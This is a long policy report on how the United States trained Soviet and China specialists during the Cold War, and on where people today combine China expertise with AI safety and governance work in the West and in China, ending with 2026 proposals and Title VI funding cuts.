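Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958 in response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik the previous October. The act was mostly about science and mathematics, but its Title VI covered languages. The National Academies' *Legislative History* describes Title VI's four main tools. The government paid up to half the cost of university centres for languages that few colleges taught, gave stipends to students of those languages, funded research on teaching, and ran courses for schoolteachers. Congress authorised roughly $15 million a year for these programmes.

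Universities opened 19 language and area centres in 1959, according to the National Foreign Language Center's *Language and area centers established*. Until then, almost all government research money for Soviet studies had gone to Harvard and Columbia. Engerman told Jordan Schneider, in *Lessons from Cold War Sovietology + DC Meetup*, that Title VI let Berkeley, Wisconsin, Indiana and Michigan build programmes of their own. He also said that foreign-language enrolments at American universities doubled between 1958 and 1962.

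Title VI can't have caused the whole increase, because enrolments in Spanish also doubled, and the new centres could not at first use Title VI money to teach it. More young people were going to college, and Sputnik had made many Americans feel ignorant about the world. Title VI's lasting effect was probably that universities hired permanent teachers of Chinese, Arabic and other languages that would otherwise have had too few students. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Programs make a case for global engagement* credits 125 successor centres on 51 campuses with training most of the country's senior area specialists. Wisconsin had an interest in praising the centres, since it had eight of them, but few places other than the centres could have trained so many people.

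The government had little control over what students did after their training. Under the law, students who took stipends were expected to teach or do other public service, but Congress later dropped even that expectation. During debate on the bill, one congressman complained that it could not make a graduate who had learned Arabic go to Lebanon.

Congress meant Title VI to be temporary, with an initial term of four years. William Dawson, a Utah Republican, doubted it would end so soon, saying, "There is nothing so permanent as a temporary Government agency." The programme did outlast that term, but it nearly ended when the Nixon administration tried to abolish it. University lobbyists and Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, saved it.

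### Studying China from Hong Kong

A 1958 agreement let small numbers of American scholars do research in the Soviet Union, but mainland China stayed closed to almost all Americans until the early 1970s. China studies was also a small field, and it was divided because the investigations that drove China specialists out of the State Department had set university scholars against one another.

The Ford Foundation began making large grants for research on contemporary China in 1959, and the main American councils for the social sciences and humanities created a joint committee to plan the field. John Lindbeck's survey *Understanding China* (1971) put Ford's spending on Chinese studies at well over $20 million in about a dozen years. Chen puts Ford's spending on research and training for all world regions at about $270 million between 1956 and 1966, so China received only a small part of the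 money.

The students usually learned Chinese in Taiwan and did their research in Hong Kong, where American foundations helped open a research centre in 1963. They read mainland newspapers and translations of radio broadcasts, and interviewed people who had recently left China. A researcher might ask a former county official how his office had handled an order from Beijing, then check the answer against a local newspaper and the accounts of other officials. David Lampton, who chaired the Education Trust's recent working group on China specialists, did his doctoral research on Chinese health policy this way.

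Some of these specialists were already trained when relations improved. Michel Oksenberg finished his doctorate at Columbia in 1969 and handled China on the National Security Council staff from 1977 to 1980. He was there when the United States established full diplomatic relations with China, twenty years after the Ford Foundation began its programme.

The research also missed the scale of the deaths from China's food shortages after 1958. Scholars in Hong Kong heard from refugees that the shortages were severe, but demographers could not estimate the death toll properly until China released census figures in the early 1980s. In 1984, one group put it at about 30 million. Interviews outside China could show how a Chinese office worked, but they were a poor way to measure a national disaster that Beijing was hiding.

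### The committee that waited for China to open

Three American scholarly bodies founded the Committee on Scholarly Communication with the People's Republic of China in 1966, the year the Cultural Revolution began to close Chinese universities. The National Academies' *Exchange Programs and Sponsors* explains that at first they hoped only to follow Chinese intellectual life and make what contacts they could, so that they would be ready when politics changed. Nixon's visit in 1972 gave them an opening, because the two countries still had no diplomatic relations and so needed private organisations to arrange exchanges.

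At first China accepted mainly short visits on subjects it considered useful or safe. The National Academies' *CSCPRC Programs, 1972-1985* lists delegations on acupuncture anaesthesia, herbal medicine and earthquakes. The Social Science Research Council's *Sino-American Social Science Exchanges in the 1970s* reports that in 1973 a Chinese official told Eleanor Sheldon, the council's head, that China's social scientists were in a period of "struggle, criticism, and transformation" and not ready for exchanges.

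The committee placed its first long-term scholars in January 1979, 13 years after its founding. It sent 13 people in the first half of that year and 52 in the next twelve months, then settled at about 40 a year. By mid-1985 it had supported 258 people, of whom 91 were graduate students, for slightly over $7.4 million of federal money:

$7.4 million ÷ 258 ≈ $29,000 each

This was the main national programme for long research stays in China, and it had only about forty places a year. Far more Americans study in China today, but most go for a short time. A country can do a lot to train specialists by providing a few dozen long stays every year.

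Access remained a problem. China sharply restricted long stays in villages in 1981, and many scholars blamed the behaviour of Steven Mosher, a Stanford anthropology student who had worked in one. Washington had also given up some bargaining power. Its exchange with Moscow required each side to host the other's scholars for the same number of months, but the United States granted visas to any Chinese student whom an American university accepted. The National Academies praises that decision but admits it left the committee with less to offer in return for access to archives and villages. The decision also let far more Chinese students come to the United States, and some of them later became leading AI scientists.

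### Foreign Area Officers

The armed forces trained their own specialists. From 1947 the US Army taught selected officers a language, sent them to graduate school and trained them in the region. It reorganised this work in the 1970s as the Foreign Area Officer programme. The Chinese course at the military's language school takes 64 weeks. With a year in the region and a year or two of graduate study, an officer trains for more than three years before starting a first job as a specialist. The Army doesn't seem to have published the total cost or number of graduates for the Cold War.

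William Odom is an example of what the training could produce. He earned a master's degree in Russian studies at Columbia, watched Soviet forces in East Germany as a liaison officer and later served at the US embassy in Moscow. From 1977 he worked in the White House for Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, where he helped write a 1980 directive on how the United States would fight a nuclear war. It put more emphasis on threatening the Soviet leadership and its means of control, because its drafters thought Soviet leaders valued these most.

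Joint expertise does not necessarily make a government less confrontational. Odom understood both the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons, and he used that knowledge to make American threats more convincing. Supporters of the directive thought this would deter an attack, while critics thought it would make Soviet leaders more likely to strike first in a crisis.

The programme also loses people to other work. Karl Eikenberry studied Chinese in Hong Kong and Nanjing and served as defence attaché in Beijing, but he became best known for commanding American-led forces in Afghanistan. Officers have long complained that time spent on a region hurts their chances of promotion. Still, people with this training can move into AI. Lieutenant Colonel Mike Cooke, a Foreign Area Officer who specialises in China, went to Stanford in 2025 to study the ethics of AI in combat, according to the university's Center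 for International Security and Cooperation.

### How some people learned both a region and nuclear weapons

No single degree covered both Soviet politics and nuclear weapons, so people usually trained in one and learned the other at a research centre or in government. The Ford Foundation helped several universities, including Harvard and Stanford, set up arms-control programmes in the 1970s. The programmes' staff included physicists who had advised presidents, so young political scientists could ask them how warheads worked.

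Fellowships paid for scientists and young scholars to learn a second field. Stanford started one for scientists in the mid-1980s because they had few chances in mid-career to learn how arms control worked, according to Spangenburg's *How to Study Arms Control*. The physicist and astronaut Sally Ride joined it after leaving NASA. From 1985 the MacArthur Foundation paid for fellowships in peace and security that required young scholars to add a skill outside their original training. The government also offered year-long posts. The State Department's *The William C. Foster Fellows Visiting Scholars Program* shows that the department was recruiting from both regional studies and nuclear physics for its arms-control offices as late as 2012.

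Condoleezza Rice went through several of these stages. She wrote her doctorate at the University of Denver on the Soviet and Czechoslovak armed forces, finished it in 1981, and joined Stanford's arms-control centre as a fellow. In 1986 she went to the Pentagon on another fellowship and worked on nuclear strategy for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By 1989, eight years after her doctorate, she was the White House's director for Soviet affairs, and she helped manage American policy as communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe.

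John Lewis, a scholar of Chinese politics, is the closest precedent for joint expertise on China. He helped found Stanford's arms-control programme in 1970 and later ran its centre with the physicist Sidney Drell. In 1988 he and Xue Litai published *China Builds the Bomb*, a history of the Chinese nuclear programme. Writing it required knowledge of both Chinese politics and weapons design. David Holloway wrote the equivalent book on the Soviet Union, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), after joining Stanford.

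All of them knew the region before they specialised in nuclear weapons. Few of the physicists seem to have learned Russian or Chinese to the same level. These are well-known successes, so they don't show how many people tried to combine the subjects and gave up. But learning the region first makes sense, because a language takes years of practice and is easiest to learn young, while someone who spends a year or two among physicists can learn enough about warheads to question them.

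### Whether government money shaped the questions

Critics say that Soviet studies served the government that paid for it, and this was partly true from the beginning. Columbia described its purpose as training specialists "to meet a national need", and Chen shows that its teachers often treated Soviet literature as a branch of state propaganda. Foundations could also interfere in appointments. In 1948 the historian H. Stuart Hughes gave up his post as deputy head of Harvard's centre after Carnegie officials objected to his support for Henry Wallace, a left-wing presidential candidate.

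Harvard's refugee interviews, the most obvious example, partly contradict the criticism. Some Air Force officers wanted the interviews to help them choose bombing targets, but the officers in charge of the contract wanted good sociology and largely got it. Engerman told Inside Higher Ed that he had expected to find a study of targets. In his account, the damage came in the 1960s, when agencies began to demand research they could use immediately. Many younger scholars also turned against government work during the Vietnam War.

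The field also neglected the many non-Russian peoples of the Soviet Union. The Harvard historian Michael Karpovich supervised eight dissertations about them, but only one became a book. Engerman points to difficult languages, closed regions and a widespread belief that ethnic loyalties would fade as the country modernised. The government seems unlikely to have caused the neglect, since officials had good reason to want to know about Ukraine.

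In the 1970s, some scholars improved on earlier funding arrangements by setting up a national council that received government money but let academics choose the projects on merit. Researchers had to submit reports that officials could read, so the government still benefited from the work it funded.

### Failing to foresee the Soviet collapse

The best-known criticism of the specialists is that hardly any of them predicted the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, though many had considered the possibility. Engerman told Schneider that predictions from the 1980s ranged from a return to Stalinism to complete breakdown, but that almost everyone then settled on the view that Moscow would muddle through, which had been the right answer for decades.

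Economists did better than political scientists. They overestimated Soviet output somewhat, but by the mid-1970s their projections showed growth slowing. Few people outside their small field noticed. Paul Samuelson's popular economics textbook kept forecasting that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, at a later date in each new edition. The specialists could barely explain their methods to anyone else, because the methods had become so technical. People who test AI models could easily have the same trouble explaining their methods to diplomats.

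Harvard's interviews may also have contributed to the failure. Their finding that the Soviet Union was stable was right in the 1950s and helped correct a dangerous American illusion. But it encouraged a generation of scholars to study Soviet society as a working system and pay less attention to whether its leaders could hold it together. In a lecture summarised in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Engerman said that the field's scholars had the ideas to understand the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev but were too busy with internal quarrels to use them. He still judged the field a great success.

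The Soviet collapse depended heavily on what Gorbachev decided, and he did not foresee it either. The specialists' failure to predict it counts seriously against them as forecasters and fits Tetlock's results, but forecasting was only part of their work.

A steadier supply of specialists might also have helped. The Ford Foundation shifted away from funding international studies at American universities around 1967, and relations with Moscow soon improved, which made the subject seem less urgent. By 1976 Harvard and Columbia were jointly appealing for money. A few years later The Christian Science Monitor's *In short (3)* warned that American study of the Soviet Union had "dangerously declined". Because training takes years, if a government funds it only when a threat seems urgent, many of the specialists will be ready only after the worst danger has passed.

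### Which of these conditions hold for China and AI

Engerman thinks the circumstances that gave rise to Soviet studies probably can't be repeated. The most important was World War II, which brought hundreds of scholars into government and got them all used to working with officials and foundations. Nothing similar has happened with AI. But the United States already knows far more about both AI and China than it knew about the Soviet Union in 1946. It has thousands of AI researchers, many of whom grew up in China, and an established profession of China specialists. It mainly lacks places where the two groups work together every day, as physicists and political scientists did at Stanford.

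The Cold War programs also depended on employers to hire their graduates. Columbia's graduates could count on jobs in a growing State Department and CIA, whereas the State Department and the National Security Council have recently been dismissing people with similar skills. Long-term funding is also less secure than it was. The Trump administration effectively cancelled Title VI's funding for the 2026 budget year five days before the year ended, according to NAICU's *International Education*.

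Limited access to China need not prevent a new effort to train specialists. American scholars learned a great deal about the Soviet Union and China while working in Munich and Hong Kong, and today's researchers also have the papers and models that Chinese companies publish. The experience of the 1960s suggests that they will be able to describe how Chinese companies and agencies work, but will have trouble detecting what the Chinese government is determined to hide.

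The biggest difference between the Cold War and AI is the time available for training. Soviet specialists could spend ten years learning about nuclear weapons and still find that most of their knowledge applied, but much of what someone learns about an AI model is out of date within a year or two. A government already in talks also can't wait for new students to finish doctorates. Carnegie officials faced a similar problem in 1947 and considered "reconversion fellowships" to turn scholars already trained in a discipline into area experts, which they thought might be the only reasonably quick method. For AI, it would be quicker to do the reverse and teach AI to people who already know China, since Chinese takes longest to learn.

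## Where people enter this work today, in the West and in China

Nobody in the West trains people in both subjects on the scale of Columbia's old Russian Institute, but some China specialists learn about AI through fellowships and jobs. Others start with AI and go to China later, or take a government post that turns out to need both. In China, people mostly enter through a few universities and state research institutes, several of which advise the government directly.

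### Careers that joined the two subjects

Kwan Yee Ng came to AI from international politics. According to her profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Kwan Yee Ng*, she took a degree in international relations at the London School of Economics and a master's at Peking University. She was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival until it closed in 2024. She then worked in Beijing with Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known scholars of the United States, and later joined Concordia AI, where she has managed Track II dialogues and work with the United Nations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by experts from many countries, lists Ng and Scott Singer as contributors.

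Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also started with China. He worked there as a journalist, then researched technology ties between the US and China, and now studies how Beijing regulates AI.

Helen Toner worked on AI policy first, at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, and then moved to Beijing in 2018 to study Chinese AI. She joined CSET when it opened in 2019 and now heads it.

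Sihao Huang studied physics and electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then spent the 2022–23 academic year in Beijing on a scholarship. He told 80,000 Hours that he watched policymakers there scramble to respond to ChatGPT, when hardly any students from American colleges were in the country. He went on to RAND and a doctorate at Oxford. But Huang was born in Guangzhou and grew up in Singapore, so he presumably didn't have to learn Chinese from scratch. An engineer who arrived with no Chinese would get much less from the same year.

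R. David Edelman learned about China through his government jobs. He told Brookings that in graduate school he wondered whether shutting down another country's internet would be an act of war. The State Department recruited him, and he worked on UN cybersecurity talks, then on 5G mobile networks and technology strategy at the White House. Each job involved talks with China or a problem that China had shaped, and even rural broadband involved China. He also says that colleagues taught him much of what he knows. Newcomers can learn this way only if agencies keep experienced staff, and the recent dismissals at the State Department and the National Security Council have made that harder.

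All five found an employer that wanted the second subject. Nobody seems to have counted the people who learned Chinese or studied AI safety and then couldn't find such a job.

### Scholarships and fellowships

The two best-known scholarships for a year in China are Schwarzman Scholars, at Tsinghua University, and the Yenching Academy, at Peking University. Schwarzman takes roughly 150 students a year for a one-year master's in global affairs, and Yenching takes roughly 120 for a master's in China studies. Both teach in English, so applicants need a first degree and good English but not Chinese. The age limit is 28 for Schwarzman and 25 for Yenching. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a guide first published in 2018, describes both as extremely competitive and suggests applying only with strong grades and an impressive achievement outside the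 classroom.

Huang was a Schwarzman scholar and Ng a Yenching scholar, but neither programme seems to publish how many of its alumni work on AI risk. Both admit people headed for business, law and politics as well as research, so the share is probably small.

A Schwarzman student interested in AI may gain as much from the people at Tsinghua as from the courses. Xue Lan, the college's dean in 2025, also leads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance and helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). About 80% of the students come from outside China, and few other places let foreigners in their twenties spend a year so close to people who advise Beijing on AI.

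A year taught in English won't enable anyone to read Chinese policy documents, however. 80,000 Hours estimates that a full-time learner can reach conversational Chinese in 6 to 18 months, but that formal written Chinese takes at least several years. At the prices in its guide, a year on a university language course in Beijing or Shanghai would cost:

12 × ($300 to $500 in fees + $1,200 in living costs) = $18,000 to $20,400

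The prices may be several years old, and a city such as Xi'an or Wuhan would cost about half as much. Either way, the years of study are a bigger obstacle than the money.

Fellowships in the West mostly teach policy or AI, and leave fellows to learn about China on their own. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance that began at Oxford, runs three-month fellowships for researchers. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, alumni of its programmes went on that year to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places. None of these three works mainly on China. In Washington, TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship place people with technical skills in congressional offices, and Horizon also places them in federal agencies and think tanks. These fellows learn about China only if their office deals with it. Federal agencies also generally want US citizens.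 The Oxford China Policy Lab is unusual because it recruits people who know China and teaches them about AI.

### Who hires them in the West

Think tanks offer the most visible jobs. 80,000 Hours names Carnegie, CSET, Brookings, GovAI and the Center for a New American Security, and expects that only a small fraction of their jobs require a security clearance. It recommends Mandarin and a background in international relations, China studies or security studies for people who want to analyse Chinese AI. It doesn't mention technical training in AI, so a China specialist can apparently get such a job first and learn the technology later.

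Beijing can make this work harder. In March 2021, it responded to European sanctions on Chinese officials by banning several European scholars and institutions from travelling to China or doing business there. They included the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, Europe's leading think tank on China.

Jobs are less certain at institutes that study the long-term risks of AI. 80,000 Hours doesn't know how many full-time China researchers these institutes could employ, and suggests that newcomers offer to work on single projects. They would have to propose the research and do it with little supervision, which suits an experienced China specialist better than a recent graduate.

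People who already work at a Western AI company can sometimes create a China role for themselves, for example by starting safety research with Chinese academics. 80,000 Hours also suggests government-relations jobs with Microsoft or Google in Beijing, but warns that Western companies may avoid contact with China for fear of bad press or political trouble. That fear is probably stronger now that the US government has used export rules to block foreign nationals' access to one of Anthropic's models.

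The biggest gap in the advice is that 80,000 Hours has not investigated jobs working on China and technology policy in the American, British or European governments, even though governments will have to staff the incident channel. Its one example of someone who reached high office after living in China is Matthew Pottinger, who reported from Beijing for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* between 1998 and 2005 and became deputy national security adviser in 2019. It thinks people who worked for foreign media in China will have less trouble than those who worked for organisations linked to the Chinese government. Pottinger's case fits that, but he also served as a US Marine officer between those jobs, which must have helped.

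### How the 80,000 Hours advice changed

80,000 Hours has probably done more than any other organisation to present this work as a career. In a 2018 guide, it added "China specialists" to its list of priority careers, and it later wrote a career review on China and AI. Both were still online in 2026, but their recommendations differed.

| | 2018 guide, as it stood in mid-2026 | AI career review, as it stood in September 2026 |
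|---|---|---|
| Subject | China and several global problems | AI safety and governance |
| Rating | Recommended | Sometimes recommended, depending on the person |
| Depth of research behind it | Medium | Shallow |
| Best suited to | People with humanities research skills and an interest in China | Policy researchers, translators and technical researchers |
| Chinese organisations working on AI safety | None explicitly working on long-term safety | 23 suggested companies, laboratories and institutes |

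The lower rating may not reflect less enthusiasm at 80,000 Hours, because the career review covers a narrower subject than the older guide, which has also been edited since 2018. The change in its advice about who should apply is more informative. In 2018, 80,000 Hours advised people with strong quantitative skills to work directly on AI or biological risks, and considered China work a better choice for people from the humanities. The career review begins with technical safety jobs at Chinese AI companies.

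The earlier guide was also aimed at a much narrower group. 80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good. The organization wanted at least ten people in that movement to spend three years or more studying the relevant subjects or living in China, with about four of them working on AI. It thought 30 or more people might have to try the career to get those ten. The newer review has no such target and treats involvement in the movement as one option among many.

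80,000 Hours opposed any attempt to spread effective altruism to the Chinese public, partly because a bad first impression would be hard to undo and the government distrusts outside groups. Some translations had already gone wrong. The first Chinese name for effective altruism suggested great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk", *shengcun weiji*, was very close to *shenghua weiji*, the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. A competent translator could have produced either phrase, because seeing the problem required knowing both the ideas and Chinese readers.

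The guide drew on several weeks of research by an expert whom 80,000 Hours does not name. He had studied at Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong, worked for J.P. Morgan and done projects for the Future of Humanity Institute. This description closely matches Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, he studied at both universities and at Harvard, and wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). If he was the expert, one of the first people to research this career later founded one of its main employers.

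80,000 Hours is frank about the limits of its advice. It expects that the median person who takes up this career will have little impact, because four conditions must all hold for a large one. AI must have major effects that people can still change, and the coordination problem must be solvable but not about to solve itself. The person must also be in the right place at the right time, and have the judgement to push decisions the right way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each condition has an even chance of holding and that they are independent. Then:

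½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or about 6%

80,000 Hours still recommends the career to suitable people, because the impact could be very large if all four conditions hold and because knowledge of China is useful in many other jobs. The second reason is a safer basis for choosing a career, since it doesn't depend on AI.

80,000 Hours also warns that people can do harm in this work. Someone who helps broker a useful compromise between Western and Chinese organisations might also make some damaging use of AI easier. A safety researcher at a Chinese AI company might mainly help it build powerful systems sooner, which would speed up the race. One person acting alone can also damage the whole field, so 80,000 Hours advises newcomers to build a network and consult it before acting. That advice matters more in a field this small, where one careless public remark could make Chinese officials wary of the next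 person who asks to meet them.

### Tsinghua and its two centres

Tsinghua University is the best place in China to find people who know both the United States and AI risk. It was founded in 1911 to prepare students for American universities, and it now trains many of China's leading engineers. Singer and colleagues say academics are one of the main ways policy ideas reach Chinese officials, because academics often advise senior party leaders. University presidents are usually party officials.

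Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy contributes most of the diplomatic knowledge. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, leads it, and 80,000 Hours says most of its members are retired government officials. It runs the Chinese side of the long-running dialogue with Brookings. Its members can presumably reach Chinese officials more easily than most American think tanks can, by calling former colleagues, though such calls leave no public record.

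The Institute for AI International Governance is closer to domestic policy. Its head, Xue Lan, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, taught in Washington in the 1990s, and advises the State Council. In 2021, an expert committee he chaired under the science ministry published ethical norms for AI, which included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. This is one of the few cases where a named expert's committee put a concern about loss of control into an official Chinese text.

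The two centres share people. Fu Ying is honorary dean of the AI governance institute, and she and Xue were both involved in the China AI Safety and Development Association. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as apparently Beijing's response to the government AI safety institutes in other countries, which had begun to work together without China. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the association's address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua.

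The association is a poor place to look for a job, because in mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Its website existed only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese, and Singer and colleagues think the change may be meant to suit foreign and domestic audiences. Fu Ying said the government supported its creation, but outsiders don't seem to know which ministry was involved. Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency.

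### State testers and university laboratories

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has the most direct access to officials because it belongs to the industry ministry. It tests AI models together with an industry alliance that the ministry guides. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed the alliance's safety commitments.

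*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes some of the academy's test results. The academy published tests of 15 models from three companies in July 2025, and in February 2026 it added risks from the most advanced models to its tests. Across its tests it has found serious risks, but it has mostly not named the models concerned. Its officials presumably know which models failed, so a tester at the academy can inform the ministry without telling the public.

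Testers also help write standards. China's cybersecurity standards committee, which publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, recently created a working group on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the group is chaired by the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research centre, and that its vice-chairs come from CAICT and a police ministry institute. Standards work is probably the best-documented way for a Chinese safety researcher to influence official rules, but it requires technical knowledge and hardly any knowledge of the United States.

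In Britain, one government institute tests models, does research and deals with foreign counterparts. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) found that several institutions share this work in China. For example, the Shanghai laboratory does technical research and evaluations, while Tsinghua's AI governance institute concentrates on international cooperation. A newcomer in China therefore has to choose early between technical and diplomatic work.

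University laboratories are a larger entry point for technical researchers. In 2024 Concordia AI counted 11 key Chinese research groups and nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. 80,000 Hours recommends groups at Peking, Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Fudan universities, some of which also work with companies. Senior professors may be able to help draft policy through their departments' links with ministries.

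Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025. The official summary of the session referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, give warning and respond to emergencies. That July, Zheng warned at the World AI Conference that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. Nobody has published what he told the Politburo about loss of control, so it is unclear whether the summary's language reflects the same concern.

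Access doesn't guarantee agreement either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a major state-affiliated think tank that accepts that people could lose control of very advanced AI but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority, because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. Official interest has since grown. In September 2026, the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's use in biology, and that the standards committee had produced a third version of its safety framework.

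### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is the Chinese employer that most clearly wants joint expertise. It is based in Beijing and calls itself a social enterprise. It tests advanced models for risk, publishes an annual survey of AI safety in China and writes regular English briefings on Chinese policy. Its briefings in May and October 2026 covered the talks between Washington and Beijing. One of its reports that year found that models were becoming better at resisting misuse but had made no progress on loss of control.

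It is harder to document how Concordia AI reaches Chinese officials. In July 2026 it held a safety forum in Shanghai during the World AI Conference, which Xi attended for the first time. The forum's participants included Xue Lan, Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI can therefore bring foreign scientists together with people who advise the government, but that is weaker evidence of influence than a seat on a standards committee. Because it is independent, foreigners may talk to it more freely than to a ministry's own institute.

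### What role citizenship plays

Citizenship matters most for jobs close to the Chinese government. Most Chinese think tanks and universities have state backing, and some of their researchers work directly with ministries, so 80,000 Hours considers Chinese citizenship an advantage there. Foreigners are unlikely to get jobs involving secret information because of the legal risks created by China's state secrets law, although no published rule bars them from every such job.

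Nationality usually matters less in translation, dialogues and research on cooperation, where a mixed staff can be useful. Technical jobs are also becoming easier for foreigners to get. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets foreign scientists and engineers stay longer and on more flexible terms, though they would still need strong Chinese to do well in most technical jobs there.

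An American could work on model safety at a Beijing laboratory but would have little chance of becoming one of the officials who use its results. Clearance rules place a similar limit on Chinese citizens in Washington. People with close ties to China may also find it harder to get think-tank jobs, even those that need no clearance. Each government therefore recruits its specialists in both fields mainly from its own citizens.

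### Which side is better supplied

Western think tanks seem to look for people who know China, while Chinese ones usually seem to prefer a first degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering, ideally followed by a master's in public policy. Young American analysts are therefore more likely to understand Chinese politics than model testing, while young Chinese analysts are more likely to need help with diplomacy. Tsinghua's security centre is an exception because it includes retired officials. The evidence for the overall pattern is career advice from one organisation, which calls its own investigation shallow.

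China has more people who know the other country first-hand, and its experts hold more formal positions near the government. American specialists more often work at independent think tanks, where they can criticise policy openly but must compete for officials' attention.

The West has more practical knowledge of the most advanced models and more institutions that specialise in testing them. Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and an annual budget of £50 million when Singer and colleagues compared it with the Chinese association, which had neither. The association's members employ testers, however, so the real gap is smaller than this comparison suggests. Jobs in Chinese companies may also teach less about catastrophic risk. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese AI developers generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that regulators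 concentrate on controlling content. ByteDance created a new safety department in 2026, and DeepSeek has advertised legal jobs with "AGI" in the title, but this doesn't show how much time the staff spend on loss of control.

The number of Chinese institutions also makes the supply of experts look larger than it is, because the same people appear in several of them. These include Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao, who leads Tsinghua's new college of AI, and Zeng Yi, who runs Beijing's municipal safety institute and sits on a national AI governance committee. Yao was born in 1946 and Fu in 1953. Their influence comes partly from long careers and personal standing, and Xi has written Yao a public letter of praise. A younger researcher who takes over one of their posts won't automatically inherit that influence, so China may also struggle to replace its senior experts.

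Nobody seems to have counted dual specialists in China. Much of what foreigners know comes from Concordia AI, which is part of the field it describes, and from the few Western researchers who read Chinese sources and interview people in China. Their work is careful, but it mostly covers experts who want to talk to foreigners. China's ministries, armed forces and intelligence services presumably employ people who follow American AI closely, but publish almost nothing about them.

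## What current proposals for training more people would yield

American proposals published in 2026 would mainly train more people to understand China, but would not ensure that any of them later learned about AI risk. The two most comprehensive sets of proposals don't mention AI.

USCET made eight recommendations in March 2026 but gave no costs for them. It asked the US government to restart its suspended exchange programmes in mainland China, create a new fellowship for serious scholars, and explain more clearly how time in China affects a security clearance. It also proposed regular talks between the two governments on education, which has no diplomatic channel like those for trade, finance, military communications and narcotics. The other recommendations include public statements of support by senior officials and research security rules that are less strict for the humanities.

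In May 2026, China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation that promotes exchange, published *America's China Expertise Gap as a Strategic Vulnerability*. The essay proposes a fellowship for 1,000 people a year, combining intensive Chinese study, time in China and a period of public service afterwards. It also proposes doubling Title VI, the federal programme for university language and area centres, and creating a "China Track" in the civil service, modelled loosely on the military's Foreign Area Officers.

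| Proposal | Made by | Stated cost per year | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen federal exchanges in mainland China | USCET | None given | The president, with Beijing's consent |
| New China fellowship | USCET, China-US Focus | $150–200 million (China-US Focus) | Congress, State and Defense departments |
| Clearer guidance on clearances | USCET | None given | Security agencies |
| Regular talks on education | USCET, China-US Focus | None given | Both governments |
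| Title VI doubled | China-US Focus | About $150 million in total | Congress and the White House |
| China career track in the civil service | China-US Focus | None given | Congress and federal agencies |

### Money that Congress voted and the White House withheld

$150 million would be almost double the $75.4 million Title VI had in 2025. But Trump requested no funding for 2026, and Congress voted $70.4 million, according to *Fiscal Year 2026 International Education Appropriations Request*, a budget summary from NAFSA, the association of international educators.

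Even that money mostly did not reach universities. A letter from the Office of Rep. Beyer (2026) records that in 2025 the Education Department had already cancelled roughly 350 Title VI grants, which covered more than 1,500 student fellowships. The department gave the money to historically Black colleges and tribal institutions instead. Education Week's *Trump, Bucking Congress Yet Again, Cancels $100 Million for Education* (2026) reports that Louis Marinelli, who studies Russia at Indiana University, had won a year's tuition, health insurance and a $20,000 stipend. A few weeks into the autumn term he learned that the grant was gone, and he took out loans. Students who hear of such cases will hesitate to plan two years of language study around federal funding.

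The department held no competition for these fellowships in 2026. In late September the White House cancelled $70 million of the year's money for international education through a "pocket rescission", a request to cancel spending made so late that the money expires before Congress can vote. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, considers pocket rescissions illegal. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the question, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback*.

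The prospects for 2027 are no better. The programme's supporters in the House asked only for the 2025 amount, which suggests they saw no chance of doubling it. The House spending committee then approved a bill with no money for Title VI, according to *House Appropriators Vote Out Education Spending Bill With Deep Cuts*, an alert from JNCL-NCLIS, which lobbies for language teaching. Representatives Deborah Ross and Valerie Foushee have introduced a bill to renew the programme's legal authority, but Carolina Public Press' *Two NC members of Congress push federal support for foreign language education* (2026) reports that the Education Department has proposed scrapping the programme's rules. The department has also dismissed the whole staff of the office that ran the programme, according to NAFSA.

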